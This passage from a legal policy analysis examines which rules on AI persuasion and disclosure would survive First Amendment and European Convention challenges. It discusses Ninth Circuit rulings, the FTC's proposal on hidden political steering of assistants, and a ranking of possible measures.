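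Sokhansanj and Arnold describe two later rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. One blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other blocked a California law that made online services report risks to children. Both requirements resemble the EU's rule that very large services assess societal risks, so a similar American rule would be vulnerable on free speech grounds.

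The Ninth Circuit made a more useful distinction on 9 November 2026, in a case about climate reports. It held that California can probably require large companies to publish emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court reasoned that these are facts that matter to investors and that reporting them does not require a company to accept blame or endorse the state's policy. But California probably cannot require reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, which companies often have to estimate. It also probably cannot require reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that those reports demand predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

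Under this approach, the reporting tier for persuasion would have a reasonable chance of surviving a free speech challenge if it only required developers to report numbers. A developer that reports an average shift of 9 points in a standard trial is describing its own product. One that has to estimate how other companies' apps affect their users is more like a company guessing its suppliers' emissions. A duty to assess "harm to democracy" would be the most vulnerable, because it requires both a forecast and a political judgement. The panel was divided, though, and further review could change this approach.

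In a pending case about AI itself, xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, partly because the summaries help the public compare models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient standard, and warned that xAI might still win later. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). In *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech advocate, announced a brief defending the law.

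Requiring companies to publish warnings carries more legal risk than requiring them to publish figures. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more cautious about required disclosures that portray a product as harmful. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, reports on a lawsuit against California's social media warning law that will test how much freedom states have to require such warnings.

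### The free-speech case against the FTC's proposal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups, told the FTC that its proposal on hidden steering violates the First Amendment. They compare the proposal to an agency deciding that newspapers promise readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a disclaimer prominent enough to satisfy the agency. They also object that the FTC's examples of distortion, such as correcting "historical injustices", come from one side of a political debate.

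In their view, disclosure doesn't solve the problem. A developer would have to declare that it had put ideology before accuracy, which is a confession about its beliefs rather than a plain fact about its product. The FTC also doesn't specify what wording would be enough, so cautious developers would avoid anything the agency might dislike.

Most of this argument would also defeat rules that people worried about mass persuasion might favour. If a law required assistants to treat both sides of political questions equally, officials would have to judge the balance, and the Court wrote in *Moody* that this is "no job for government". An assistant's dominance of the market wouldn't change this. The groups cite *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Court struck down a law giving candidates a right of reply in newspapers, despite the argument that a few owners controlled the press. The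 case for premise 5 relies partly on much the same argument, that a dominant assistant has no rival of equal size. The groups would rely on competition law instead.

The groups' argument is weaker against a narrower version of the FTC's theory. If a newspaper took money from landlords while advertising that it didn't, its false statement would be about the product, not housing policy. The same would be true of a developer that advertised an assistant as having no political instructions but instructed it to favour one side on rent control. The groups accept that the FTC can punish false claims about what a product does. They object to inferring a promise of neutrality from a slogan and then policing the assistant's answers. On that view, a developer that promises nothing specific can continue to have its assistant favour one side.

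The groups also suggest disclosure rules that might survive a free speech challenge, including one requiring commercial developers to publish their models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The text already exists, so publishing it doesn't require a developer to adopt anyone's opinion. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Such a rule would not reveal bias that came from training.

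### Proportionality in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects expression, but it expressly allows restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". Judges weigh the restriction against the good it does and give national parliaments some leeway.

In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The advertiser was a campaign group, but the majority accepted that a general ban could protect democratic debate from wealthy groups that would otherwise buy access to the most influential media. The US Supreme Court had rejected that kind of reasoning in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), where it held that government may not restrict some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of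 others.

European legislators therefore have some, though limited, room to treat an imbalance of persuasive power as a harm in itself. The vote was nine to eight, and the majority thought that the internet had less impact than broadcasting because people choose what to look at there. A government that restricted AI persuasion would have to show why a conversation with a model is different, perhaps by citing the experiments in which models persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. A total ban on honest AI campaigning would still be hard to justify if a consent rule would achieve most of the same aim.

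### Which rules would survive in the United States

The table ranks measures from most to least likely to survive a free speech challenge. The ranking is a prediction, because most recent rulings are preliminary and the Supreme Court has not decided a case about a chatbot's answers.

| Measure | Prospects | Cases it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false claims about a product | Very good | Sales; companion and tilted assistant if the company misdescribed them |
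| Duties to test a model and report the figures | Good, if the figures describe the developer's own model | Companion and tilted assistant; in the campaign case, only the model's ability |
| Publishing system prompts | Fairly good | Tilted assistant and companion, if the prompt contains the tactic |
| Consent before automated texts of any kind | Fairly good | Campaign |
| Design rules for minors | Uncertain, though states have won recent rulings | Companion, for children only |
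| A ban on guilt-tripping adults | Doubtful, because it depends on content | Companion |
| Labels on AI-generated political messages | Doubtful, especially if only attacks need them | Campaign |
| Required neutrality, or limits on political persuasion | Very poor | Tilted assistant and campaign |

Reporting duties rank high partly because they do not stop a developer from releasing a model or restrict the model's answers. They would be even safer if developers reported sensitive results to the state in confidence, but journalists and rival companies could not then check those results.

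A ban on messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures has much better prospects than the last row suggests. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit such messages. A state could therefore punish a campaign whose agents deliberately gave people the wrong election date.
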